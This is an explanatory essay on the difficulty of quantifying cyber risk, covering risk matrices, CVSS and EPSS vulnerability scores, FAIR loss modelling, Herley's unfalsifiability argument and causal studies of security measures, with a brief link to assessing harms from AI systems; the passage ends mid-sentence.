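# Is cybersecurity risk a problem of measurement? The difficulties of quantifying cyber risk and what they mean for AI systems

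## What does it mean to call cyber risk a measurement problem?

Cyber risk is the possibility of loss from computer systems failing or being attacked, and how likely that loss is. Companies consider it when they set security budgets, insurers when they price policies, and governments when they decide what to require of companies and insurers. Quantifying it usually means estimating a frequency (how many harmful events happen a year) and a distribution of losses (how likely an event is to cause losses of different sizes, in money). Security specialists have worked on this for more than twenty years, and they disagree about why it remains so hard. Some think the field lacks good data and instruments, which more work could provide, while others think the risk itself changes too quickly to be measured well. The dispute now matters for AI systems too, because the people who test them for dangerous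 abilities, or insure the losses they cause, have to quantify harms that are rare and that an attacker may cause deliberately.

### The basic terms

Suppose a haulage company keeps its bookings and lorry schedules on one server. Criminals may attack it with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The criminals are the threat, which is whoever or whatever could do the harm. The server's remote-access software has a known flaw, and nobody has installed the fix. That flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness the threat can use. Exposure is what the attacker can reach and the company could lose. Here, that is the server, because it accepts connections from the open internet, and the income from each day the company cannot schedule its lorries. Impact is the harm if the attack succeeds, including idle drivers, the cost of rebuilding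 the server and the loss of customers. Risk combines all of these into the possible losses and the likelihood of each.

Expected annual loss is the average number of loss events a year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose a company suffers a successful attack once every twenty years on average, at an average cost of $2 million. Its expected annual loss is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000. In most years the company loses nothing, but in a year with an attack it loses about $2 million and may go bankrupt. A company that loses fifty laptops a year at $2,000 each has the same expected annual loss but a much milder problem, so analysts want the whole distribution of losses as well as the average.

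In his lecture *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, the MIT internet policy researcher Daniel Weitzner (2024) estimated the annual cyber losses a municipality should expect. He multiplied an annual probability of 0.016 by an average loss of $157,688 to get $2,523 a year for a town with average defences, then adjusted for the quality of the defences. Security 30% below average multiplied the figure by 4.75, to about $11,980, while security 10% above average cut it to about $1,493. Loss models such as FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) elaborate the same multiplication. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know whether 0.016 will hold next year or what it means for one town to be 30% less secure than another.

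In *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk*, Oltramari and Kott (2018) collected official definitions of cyber risk and found that standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly combine the likelihood of a harmful event with the size of its impact. They also found that security practitioners describe cyber risk in terms of adversaries and do not use those two concepts. This evidence concerns vocabulary and does not show whether anyone could estimate the likelihoods, but it suggests that practitioners who are asked for likelihoods in surveys are being asked for something they do not normally think about.

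### Two readings of the claim

Calling cyber risk a "measurement problem" can mean that the risk is a real quantity that nobody has measured well. On this reading, there is a true rate at which gangs hack haulage companies of a given size, much as there is for engine fires in lorries, but we lack the records, shared definitions and instruments to measure it. The remedy is then mostly institutional: making victims report, agreeing on terms, and waiting for the records to build up.

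The other reading is that the quantity is unstable or ill-defined. How often gangs break into haulage companies depends on what the gangs decide to do next, which depends on what the companies do, what ransoms other industries pay and which software flaws come to light. Five years of records describe a process that has since changed, and collecting ten years of records would not fix that. At the extreme, there is no well-founded probability to find, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. If this reading is correct, a government statistics office for cyber incidents would produce a good history of them, but not the forecasting tool it would provide under the first reading.

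Both positions have adherents. In *Preliminary Observations on the Utility of Measuring Cybersecurity*, Paul Rosenzweig (2019), a former US homeland security official, described three camps he found when he talked to people across the industry. Large network operators and platform companies mostly said they already had good internal metrics, but none would share the data. A group of academics and practitioners called the search for metrics hopeless because threats change faster than anyone can revise a metric. Most of the firms that only buy and run security liked the idea of measuring it and wanted to know how that would work.

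Rosenzweig doubts that measuring cyber risk is hopeless, though he calls his evidence anecdotal. He argues that the many experts who believe companies defend themselves better than they did ten years ago must be using some measure, even an unspoken one. He adds that good metrics exist for credit card fraud, which also depends on inventive thieves. That comparison is limited, because card issuers see a steady stream of small, similar losses, while the haulage company may see one large loss in twenty years. Rosenzweig accepts that a count of breaches may mean something only across a large sample of firms, which would leave a single firm without a number of its own. Outsiders cannot check the claims of companies that say they have solved the problem.

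Both readings can be true of the same risk. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) gives reasons for each. Vendors resist opening their products to evaluators, and licence terms may forbid customers to examine them, which makes data harder to get. The report also calls cyber risk "non-stochastic", in contrast to the risks that actuaries estimate from records, and warns of hidden correlations through components that many systems share. For the haulage company, the cost of rebuilding a server is probably stable enough to estimate from good records, but the number of gangs that will take an interest in haulage next year is not.

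### Two meanings of measurement

People who disagree about whether cyber risk can be measured partly disagree about what "measurement" means. Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant who writes on decisions under uncertainty, counts any observation that reduces uncertainty about a quantity as a measurement of it, even if the result is imprecise. Suppose an analyst initially thinks the haulage company's yearly chance of a successful attack is between 1% and 20%. She then finds eleven successful attacks in five years of records from forty similar companies. That is eleven in 200 company-years, or 5.5% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. This range is narrower than her first one, so by Hubbard's definition she has measured the company's chance of a successful attack.

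Dan Geer, an electrical engineer and statistician who has argued for security metrics since the early 2000s, wrote a foreword recommending Hubbard and Seiersen's *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. Geer (2016) set a similarly modest standard, writing that security metrics are worth pursuing only to support decisions, and that the trend matters more for this purpose than the exact level. A company that knows its risk has halved can act without knowing whether it fell from 10% to 5% or from 6% to 3%.

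The physical sciences have a stricter standard for measurement. The quantity must be stable, and the instrument must give consistent readings when someone else repeats the test. The National Academies give the example of a rope. An engineer can predict its tensile strength from a model, then check the prediction by pulling the rope until it breaks. They write that few predictive security metrics are "reliable, quantifiable, and repeatable" in that way.

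Almost nobody has measured cyber risk by the stricter standard, but many organisations already do so by Hubbard's, if crudely, which makes the claim that "it can't be measured" false by his definition. The second reading of the claim is also partly compatible with his definition, because observing a shifting quantity still reduces uncertainty for a while. But a narrower range reduces uncertainty only if there is still good reason to believe it. The analyst's interval of 3% to 10% assumes that the 200 company-years resemble one another, that the attacks were independent, and that next year will resemble the last five. If a gang starts attacking haulage companies in the spring, she will be more confident than a colleague who kept the range of 1% to 20%, but worse informed.

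So the looser definition requires a way to score estimates afterwards, and rare events give few chances to do so. INFORMS (2016), the American society for operations research, described this difficulty in forecasting insider threats (attacks by an organisation's own people). Proven cases are rare and slow to investigate, and courts and investigators usually withhold the important details until the prosecution ends. For this and other reasons, many security professionals resist quantitative models even where some data exist.

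### The 2003 goals and the lists of hard problems

Confidence in numbers was high at the start of the century. In slides from 2002, Dan Geer announced that risk management had won and defined annual loss expectancy as a sum of probabilities multiplied by business impact. *Information Security: Why the Future Belongs to the Quants* (Geer, Soo Hoo and Jaquith, 2003) listed questions that security experts could not answer, though any other part of a business could: whether a company was safer than a year earlier, what its security spending had achieved, and how it compared with similar firms.

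In November 2003 the Computing Research Association brought together about fifty specialists to set long-term research goals. One of the four goals in its report, *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing* (2006), was to develop, within ten years, quantitative management of IT risk at least as effective as that of financial risk. Its argument was that managers compare the cost of a security measure with the losses it should prevent, but this comparison is valid only if more spending buys more security, which nobody could show. Reported incidents had grown from six in 1988 to more than 143,000 in 2003, yet security's share of IT spending had fallen since September 2001.

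The participants saw obstacles of both kinds. Records were scarce because companies kept their data to themselves, since the first to disclose gains nothing and may appear to admit negligence. The other obstacle was mathematical. Engineers usually model failures as independent, like separate coin flips, but in networked systems one failure can bring down many components together. The participants also warned that measuring the wrong thing is worse than measuring nothing. They asked for measures that are consistent, unbiased and unambiguous, a standard much closer to the rope example than to Hubbard's view of measurement.

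The INFOSEC Research Council, a group of US agencies that sponsor security research, also included metrics in its lists of the field's hardest problems. According to a briefing by Maughan (2006), security metrics were on the first list, and enterprise-level security metrics were among the eight topics on the 2005 list. The council's *Hard Problem List* (2005) has an appendix on the subject. A Department of Homeland Security page, *Enterprise Level Security Metrics and Usability*, takes the second reading, attributing the lack of agreement on metrics partly to the rapid evolution of IT and the shifting focus of adversaries.

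The US National Security Agency's research programme later settled on five hard problems, one of which calls for metrics and models that can predict, or confirm, whether a system preserves given security properties in a given context. In *Risk and the Five Hard Problems of Cybersecurity* (2019), Scala, Reilly and colleagues, who come from risk analysis, note that the 21-page document behind the five problems uses the word "risk" eight times. They also object to the term "metrics", because in ordinary analytics a metric summarises past and present data, while a probability about the future is a forecast. The agency was partly asking for forecasts but calling them metrics. They are hopeful that risk analysts could bring to cybersecurity the methods they have used on terrorism and nuclear smuggling, where data are scarce and opponents clever. Those precedents show that analysis is possible in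 such fields, but not that its forecasts were accurate.

The ten years ended in 2013. DeMillo and Spafford (2024) report in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* that when the conference organisers asked participants to grade the results two decades on, many answered that "not a single challenge was met". The final grades, published in Georgia Tech's *Pass or Fail?*, were slightly more lenient. The risk goal received an "Incomplete", with the comment that customers still do not know how much protection a dollar buys. The National Academies put risk assessment first on their 2025 list and added that the use of AI within systems makes it harder.

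### The policy case for better numbers

Governments have the same trouble as firms. The US Government Accountability Office criticised the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy for lacking outcome measures. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, the White House office responsible replied that such measures did not exist for cybersecurity in general. Without them, officials can count how many organisations adopt a practice and still not know whether it helps. For example, NIST once advised people to use complex passwords and change them often. Users responded by rotating similar passwords and adding predictable endings such as "123!", which attackers learned to guess.

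The Atlantic Council proposes counting harm: money lost, services down, people hurt, and information stolen. It wants existing incident-reporting rules to require consistent, updated estimates of impact, and one federal body to publish the totals. The German Marshall Fund's *Quantifying Risk* goes further and proposes a Bureau of Cyber Statistics, along with a safety board to investigate incidents. It also states that the situation is worse than in 2003. Rosenzweig's point about yardsticks applies to that claim too, since showing that security has deteriorated also requires a measure.

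The case for counting harm is strong for past losses but weaker for forecasts, and even explaining past losses takes more than a total. The Atlantic Council mentions that US agencies stepped up operations against ransomware gangs while Microsoft's figures appeared to show attacks nearly tripling. The operations may have failed, or attacks might have quadrupled without them. A better count of losses would narrow the possibilities, but someone would still have to work out what the attackers would have done without the operations.

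The benefit of better records depends on four difficulties, all of which the haulage company faces. It cannot observe its own security directly. A quiet year may reflect good defences, or only that no gang has tried to break into the server yet. The losses that matter most are rare and very large, so its history contains almost none. The attackers adapt, and when the company closes one route they look for another. And if the flaw lies in software that thousands of companies use, the company and every other firm its insurer covers may suffer losses at the same time.

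## How do organisations put a number on cyber risk?

Organisations put numbers on cyber risk despite these difficulties. Their methods range from coloured grids that need no data to simulations of thousands of imaginary years.

### Risk matrices

The crudest common method is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. A manager at the haulage company might judge a ransomware attack "unlikely" but "critical", find the matching cell, and read off a colour or a word such as "medium". Many organisations also number the levels and multiply them, so a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 give a risk of 6. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that such numbers only give an order, like finishing positions in a race, so the 6 has no meaning.

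Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can even rank risks in the wrong order. One of his examples, which Krisper retells, applies the grid in a US military safety standard to two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency level, so the size of a single spill decides the rating, and the first leak is rated "medium" and the second "high". But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

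This happens because the grid's cells have straight horizontal and vertical edges, while points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve if risk is likelihood times impact. The curves cut through cells, so some points in a lower-rated cell carry more risk than some points in the higher-rated cell beside it.

Cox then asked what a designer could still guarantee. The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) goes through his proof. The proof starts from the modest requirement that every risk in a red (top-rated) cell be larger than every risk in a green (bottom-rated) one. No red cell can then share an edge with a green one, because the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it. Cox also required that a gradual increase in risk not jump from green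 straight to red, and that equal risks get the same colour at the two extremes. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets all these requirements: green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

Even this scheme puts some risks in the wrong order. Suppose the haulage company divides yearly likelihood into thirds, and losses of up to $3 million into three $1 million bands. A 65% chance of losing $2.9 million is rated yellow, with an expected loss of $1.89 million. A 68% chance of losing $2.1 million is rated red, though its expected loss is only $1.43 million.

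The errors are worst when likely events are mild and unlikely ones severe, as with the lost laptops and the ransomware attack. Suppose a two-by-two matrix splits likelihood at 50% and loss at $500,000, and the company faces three risks: a 65% chance of losing $100,000, a 35% chance of losing $400,000 and a 10% chance of losing $650,000. The matrix rates the first and last "medium" because each falls in the upper half of one scale. It rates the 35% risk "low" because that risk falls in the lower half of both, but its expected loss is $140,000, against $65,000 for each of the others. A manager who used the matrix to compare the low risk with either medium one would be wrong every time, so she would do better by tossing a coin. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, he accepts that they can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise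 together, but adds that the opposite pattern may be common in practice.

Cox's proof applies to people who calculate risk by multiplying likelihood by impact. In the comments on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, replied that his programme defined every level in specific engineering terms and did not multiply them. Jack Freund, co-author of a book on the FAIR method, makes a broader defence in an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. He argues that a ranked score contains some information about risk even though it doesn't measure loss, and that investors use ranked credit ratings such as AAA all the time. Investors can check how often AAA borrowers default, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions.

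### Scores for software flaws

Security teams also need to rank individual software flaws, because companies cannot fix them all. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, listed more than 318,000 by mid-2026. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, in which the typical company fixed about 15% of its open flaws in a month.

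The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. As the SANS Internet Storm Center explains, the score reflects factors such as the complexity of an attack, the access an attacker needs first, and the damage a successful attack would do. It does not measure how likely an attack is, so a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs use every week. People also disagree about the scores. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a study of CVSS ratings by 73 people, in which experienced professionals had no clear advantage over security students.

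The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the missing likelihood as a probability between 0 and 1 that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, and updates it daily. GitHub (2024), which shows the scores to software developers, gives the example of a flaw with a score of 90.5% at the 95th percentile. This means the flaw has a 90.5% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than 95% of other flaws.

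As the US health agency CMS points out in its guidance, an EPSS score is the probability of an attempt on some system somewhere in the world, and it covers only the threat component of risk. If the flaw in the haulage company's remote-access software has a score of 0.9, sensors will probably record an attempt to exploit it somewhere this month. The company still does not know how likely gangs are to try it on its own server, or what a successful attack would cost.

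Unlike most numbers in security, EPSS scores can be checked within weeks. Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 on a year of data ending in October 2022, using 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone had published code to exploit it. They then made predictions as of 1 December 2022 for about 192,000 flaws and compared the predictions with the attacks that four networks of sensors recorded over the next 30 days. They measured efficiency, the share of flaws selected for fixing that attackers then tried to exploit, and coverage, the share of attacked flaws that had been selected.

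Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the flaws under attack, but it would have required fixing 58% of all published flaws. With EPSS, a company could have reached the same coverage by fixing 7%. The EPSS probabilities also matched the observed frequencies closely. For example, about three in ten flaws with a score near 0.3 came under attack. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect) of 0.0162 and call it very low. But low Brier scores are easy to get for rare events. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS did clearly better than that, but by less than its score alone suggests.

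The current version, the fifth, appeared on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which develops the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Jacobs and colleagues reported 0.779 for version 3, but they tested it on different data, so its higher score does not show that later versions are worse. The company's *Introducing EPSS v4* does report that version 3 slowly became slightly less accurate over its two years of use. The second reading of the measurement problem predicts such a decline, but this one was slow enough for the developers to correct by retraining.

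An independent comparison gave less decisive results. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, imagined a team that can examine only 5% of new flaws and chooses them by either CVSS or EPSS version 4, using scores from 30 days after publication. They counted how many of the selected flaws the US government added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities within the next 180 days. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS selected 16 of the 40 that were later listed, and CVSS selected 5. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS selected 3 of 11 and CVSS selected 4. The second result depends on how the team breaks ties. CVSS scores have only one decimal place, and so many flaws share the score of 9.8 that the tie-breaker, publication date, decided 589 of the 758 places in the CVSS selection. In each period, more than half of the flaws that the government later listed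 were in neither selection.

One vulnerability in their data shows how both scores can change. A week after its publication in December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from one provider and an EPSS score of 0.035. By day 30, the US National Vulnerability Database had rated its severity at 8.8, too low to be selected by CVSS, and its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. The government listed it as exploited in March.

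The tests of EPSS also have limits. The sensors recognise only the attacks they are programmed to detect, and they mostly watch systems that face the internet. They record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Outsiders also cannot rerun the model because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) notes, its maintainers do not release the underlying data or code. An analyst at CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, raised similar concerns about an earlier version. Still, EPSS is good evidence that attackers' behaviour can be forecast to some degree. It works at the scale of the whole internet, where Empirical Security counts about 12,000 flaws under attack every month.

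### FAIR: from attacks to money

To estimate how much money its flaws could cost it, a company needs a model of its own losses. FAIR is the most explicit of the common methods. The analyst first chooses a scenario, such as a criminal gang encrypting the haulage company's booking server. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, claims in *Measuring Cyber Risk Requires Two Models, Not One* that vague scenarios are the main reason two analysts get different answers for the same risk.

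The analyst then estimates how often the loss will happen, using the steps that Xin, He and colleagues (2026) set out in *A cyber risk economics model for organization-wide risk management*. The analyst first multiplies contact frequency, which is how often attackers come across the server, by the probability of action, which is the chance that they attack when they do. This gives the threat event frequency, which the analyst multiplies by vulnerability to get the expected number of loss events. In FAIR, vulnerability means the probability that an attack succeeds, and it depends on the attackers' capability relative to the strength of the defences. If gangs come across the server 20 times a year, attack 5% of the time and succeed in 20% of their attacks, the company can expect 20 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2 loss events a year, or one every five years.

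The other half of the model is loss magnitude. Primary losses come directly from the event, such as the cost of investigating it and rebuilding the server. Secondary losses come from how others react, such as when customers leave or a regulator imposes a fine.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so experts give ranges. In Xin and colleagues' version, each type of loss has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and a smooth curve called a PERT distribution spreads the probability between them. The choice of maximum matters a great deal because larger losses are impossible in the model.

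A computer then combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. For each simulated year, it randomly draws whether an attack succeeds and, if so, how much each type of loss costs, then adds up the losses. After 10,000 simulated years, the analyst counts how many had losses above each amount. If losses exceeded $10 million in 250 of them, the company has a 2.5% chance of losing more than that in a year. Plotting these chances for every amount gives a loss exceedance curve, which executives can compare with the losses the company could survive.

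### How much depends on one input

The result can be very sensitive to the spread of the losses. Suppose the haulage company expects 0.2 events a year, and its experts agree that half of all successful attacks would cost less than $1 million. They model the losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The spread of that curve, sigma, determines how far losses tend to fall from the median. With a sigma of 1, 90% of losses are between about $190,000 and $5.2 million, while with a sigma of 2, the range is about $37,000 to $27 million.

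The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by exp(sigma² / 2), so it rises quickly as sigma grows:

| | Sigma 1 | Sigma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss per event | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mean loss per event | $1.65 million | $7.4 million |
| 99th percentile of loss per event | $10 million | $105 million |
| Expected annual loss | $0.33 million | $1.48 million |
| Yearly chance of an event costing over $10 million | 0.2% | 2.5% |

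Doubling the frequency of attacks would double the expected annual loss, but doubling sigma would multiply it by about 4.5. A risk matrix would put the two cases in the same cell if the company rated severity by the typical loss. A power-law distribution, which has an even heavier tail, could produce a larger gap.

Few companies can estimate sigma from their own history. At 0.2 events a year, the haulage company would take 25 years on average to have five losses. If the estimate from those five losses were 1, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.9, even if the attacks had not changed in 25 years. Simulating more years does not help, because it only makes the result more precise for the sigma the analyst entered.

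Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a security product would halve the frequency of successful attacks, saving the company about $165,000 a year if sigma is 1 and about $740,000 if sigma is 2. If the product costs $100,000 a year, the company should buy it either way. If it costs $500,000, the choice depends on sigma, which the company cannot estimate well. With FAIR, the managers can at least see what they disagree about, which they could not do with a yellow cell.

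### Calibrated experts and tests against real losses

When companies don't have enough records, they rely on experts to estimate the ranges. An expert is calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so that about 90% of her 90% ranges contain the true value. In calibration training, people answer many questions with ranges and then see the correct answers, so they can learn whether their ranges are too narrow.

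Advocates of FAIR strongly emphasise this skill. In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just "Guessing"?*, the author describes asking people to estimate his height. They will not bet $1,000 on "about six feet", but they would bet their lives on a range from one inch to ten feet, and with some thought they can narrow the range to about a foot. He calls careful estimation a proven way to reduce uncertainty. He acknowledges that cyber losses differ from heights but claims the differences do not matter, and leaves his reasons for another post.

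His example shows that people can express uncertainty honestly, but not that training improves estimates of cyber losses. People have seen thousands of adults and can check a guess with a tape measure, while an expert on ransomware at haulage companies may have seen only two cases. By practising on questions with known answers, she could learn to widen her ranges when she is unsure. That would be useful, but she still would not know whether sigma is 1 or 2. To show that the training helps here, someone would have to compare trained and untrained experts' ranges with cyber losses that happened later.

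The same kind of test would be the best evidence for the models themselves. Xin and colleagues tried their version of FAIR on the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, and their estimate fell within the range of reported losses. This is weak support, because they reconstructed a famous breach after its costs were public, and a single breach cannot show whether the model gets frequencies right. In two other case studies, of a small education company in China and a large UK retailer, they assessed whether the model helped people discuss risk but did not test its forecasts. Outsiders would struggle to run such tests on commercial products because, according to Xin and colleagues, several leading tools give companies a dollar figure without fully revealing the assumptions behind it.

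A proper test would work like the one for EPSS. Many companies would record their forecasts and later compare them with their losses. At 0.2 events a year, one haulage company would need a century to record twenty losses, but a hundred similar companies could record that many in about a year if they were willing to share their forecasts and losses.

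## Can the security of a system be observed?

To use FAIR, the haulage company's analyst has to enter the probability that an attack succeeds, which depends on how good its defences are. She can check indicators of this, such as how quickly staff install updates and which services accept connections from the internet, but she cannot observe the company's level of security directly. Statisticians call such a property a latent variable, because they have to infer it from indicators, much as psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions.

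Tests are better at showing that a system is insecure than that it is secure. Suppose a company hires a penetration tester, a specialist who tries to break in with its permission. If the tester succeeds, the defences certainly have a flaw. If the tester fails, the defences may be sound, or the tester may have run out of time or ideas, and attackers with more of either could still get in.

A quiet year is just as ambiguous. Gangs may have left the company alone, or someone may have copied the customer list without anyone noticing. Suppose companies with good defences have a 2% chance of a successful attack each year, companies with poor defences have a 10% chance, and the managers initially think their company is equally likely to be either kind. After one quiet year, they should raise the probability that their defences are good from 50% to only 52%. Ten quiet years would raise it to 70%,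 or to 60% if they would notice only half of all successful attacks. Both ten-year figures assume that neither the defences nor the attackers change during that time.

### Herley's argument

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued from this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can refute any claim that a particular measure is necessary for security.

If a "secure" password is one that nobody will ever guess, no observation can refute the claim that a password needs at least eight characters to be secure. Refuting it would take a shorter password that is secure, and no period of safe use can prove that a password is. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but it is not a counterexample, because someone may guess it tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to any other security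 measure. Experts therefore have reasons to add to their advice when new attacks appear, but no observation can give them a reason to remove any of it.

Herley considered several ways around this problem. A company could define security as meeting a list of design goals, which it can check. A successful attack on a system that meets them all would show that the list is too short, but nothing could show that it is too long. Or the company could call a system secure only if a bad outcome is impossible. Nobody can observe an impossibility, so the company would need a proof, which has to start from assumptions about attackers. If the proof wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, but if it wrongly assumes that they can, the company will pay for a defence it doesn't need and never find out.

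The most promising solution is to claim only that a measure improves security, not that it is necessary. Researchers could then compare people who use the measure with people who do not, and less harm among the users would confirm the claim. But if they find no difference, supporters of the measure can still defend it. It may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that the study was too small to detect a difference. Herley gives the example of an attack that hits one user in a million each year. To study it, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

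Sample size is a problem for much more common attacks too. Suppose 5.5% of haulage companies suffer a successful attack each year, and a security product would halve that. A year-long randomised trial would need about 800 companies with the product and 800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial with 50 in each group would probably miss the effect, so finding none would be only weak evidence that the product doesn't work.

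Herley mainly worries that useless measures accumulate. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one website from endangering the others, but experts tend to present such measures as necessary. Someone with a different, reasonably strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising 1,362 digits of pi. People cannot follow all the advice, so they need to know which parts matter most, but Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about that.

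Herley points out that his argument does not show that any of these measures is useless. Claims that a measure is sufficient can also still be refuted, because a single successful attack disproves them. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through such counterexamples, as Karl Popper said of scientific theories and Imre Lakatos of mathematical ones. This would help researchers find out which defences fail, but not which are unnecessary.

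A comparative claim can be confirmed or refuted if it specifies the conditions, the outcome and the period. One example is the claim that haulage companies with internet-facing servers will suffer fewer ransomware attacks over the next year if they adopt a certain product. If a large enough study found no difference, the claim would be false. Herley accepts that such claims can be tested. This makes his argument a much stronger objection to security checklists than to quantification, because an estimated frequency of attacks always refers to a period, usually a year. He also uses the argument to defend risk analysis against the complaint that analysts have to guess the probabilities of many attacks. He replies that people who choose between unfalsifiable claims also rely on subjective judgement.

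### Threat, exposure, security and harm

To test comparative claims, researchers usually have to compare firms that chose their own defences, and those firms differ in other ways. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a systematic review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, proposed a causal model to deal with this. According to von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg (2022), in *More Security, less Harm?*, who applied the model to German firms, it has four main parts:

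- Threat is the pressure from attackers. Without it there is no harm, however weak the defences.
- Exposure amplifies the effect of the threat. It includes the number of ways into a firm's systems (surface exposure) and what an attacker could compromise once inside (asset exposure).
- Security reduces the effect of the threat. The detailed version of the model separates preventive security, which keeps attackers out, from reactive security, which limits the damage afterwards.
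- Harm is what the firm loses as a result.

None of the four can be observed directly, so researchers have to find indicators for each. Von Skarczinski and colleagues took theirs from a telephone survey of 5,000 firms. For exposure, these included the number of sites a firm had, whether it exported, and whether it had special products or a special reputation. For security, they used the security measures that firms reported having, and for harm, the hours of downtime and the costs that respondents estimated. Even harm was hard to observe. Of the 2,004 firms that described an incident from the past year, only 996 gave a cost, and only 493 had complete enough answers for the main analysis.

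The survey had no adequate indicator of threat, so the researchers assumed that firms' characteristics would reflect it. That is a risky assumption. Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure*, which uses the security vendor's own data, reports that organisations in the same industry faced substantially different levels of attack pressure.

### Why better-defended firms can report more incidents

Threat and exposure matter because they also influence how much security a firm buys. Suppose a researcher collects a year of records from 2,000 invented firms, half with weak security and half with strong security:

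| Firms with an incident | Weak security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 36 of 900 (4%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Large firms | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| All firms | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 124 of 1,000 (12.4%) |

Strong security halves the risk for both small and large firms. In the bottom row, which combines the two groups, firms with strong security have nearly twice the risk because most of them are large, and large firms have more systems to attack and more to steal. To control for size, the researcher can apply the table's rates for each level of security to all 1,100 small firms and all 900 large ones. There would have been 314 incidents if every firm had weak security and 157 if every firm had strong security.

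Woods and Böhme found the same kind of error in published research, where simple comparisons suggested that firms that spent more on security or applied updates suffered more compromises. Their review covered several disciplines. *Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Böhme, 2021), a seminar summary of the work, lists its data as stock prices, financial disclosures, insurance claims, news reports of breaches, technical measurements and surveys. When studies accounted for threat and exposure, indicators of security did help explain which firms were compromised, especially in studies that used several indicators at once. This makes sense if security is latent. A firm may install updates quickly for reasons that have little to do with its general security, but if it also closes unused services and restricts administrator accounts, its defences are probably good.

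Böhme adds that missing variables and biased samples cast doubt on many results, and that exposure explained more of the variation between firms than preventive security did. For example, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) describes a study of web hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network, such as phishing sites. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

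These results are consistent with security making a substantial difference. In the invented table, strong security prevents half the incidents. Size matters more there too, since large firms have 7.5 times the incident rate of small ones with the same level of security, but the haulage company can improve its security without shrinking its business. The studies did not show which measures to buy, however. Woods and Seymour report that the 2021 review found an answer to that question "unavailable based on current evidence".

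### An attempt to isolate cause and effect

Even after controlling for exposure, timing remains a problem. Many firms buy security after an attack, so a later survey finds good defences at firms that have had incidents. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to deal with both problems using an official Israeli survey from 2020–21. Participation was compulsory, and 2,020 of the 2,500 firms responded. The survey asked firms which of twenty security measures they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past twelve months.

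The researchers selected six basic measures: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and avoiding software its maker no longer supports. In the initial results, firms with all six were 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an incident, even after the researchers adjusted for size, revenue, industry and use of online services.

Gandal and colleagues then used instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that leads some firms to adopt more security but has no other effect on incidents. In June 2017 the Israeli government published detailed guidance on cyber defence. In the survey, 993 firms knew about the guidance, and 384 of them said they had implemented it fully. The researchers took full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and reasoned that vigilant firms had probably adopted their defences before the year in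 question.

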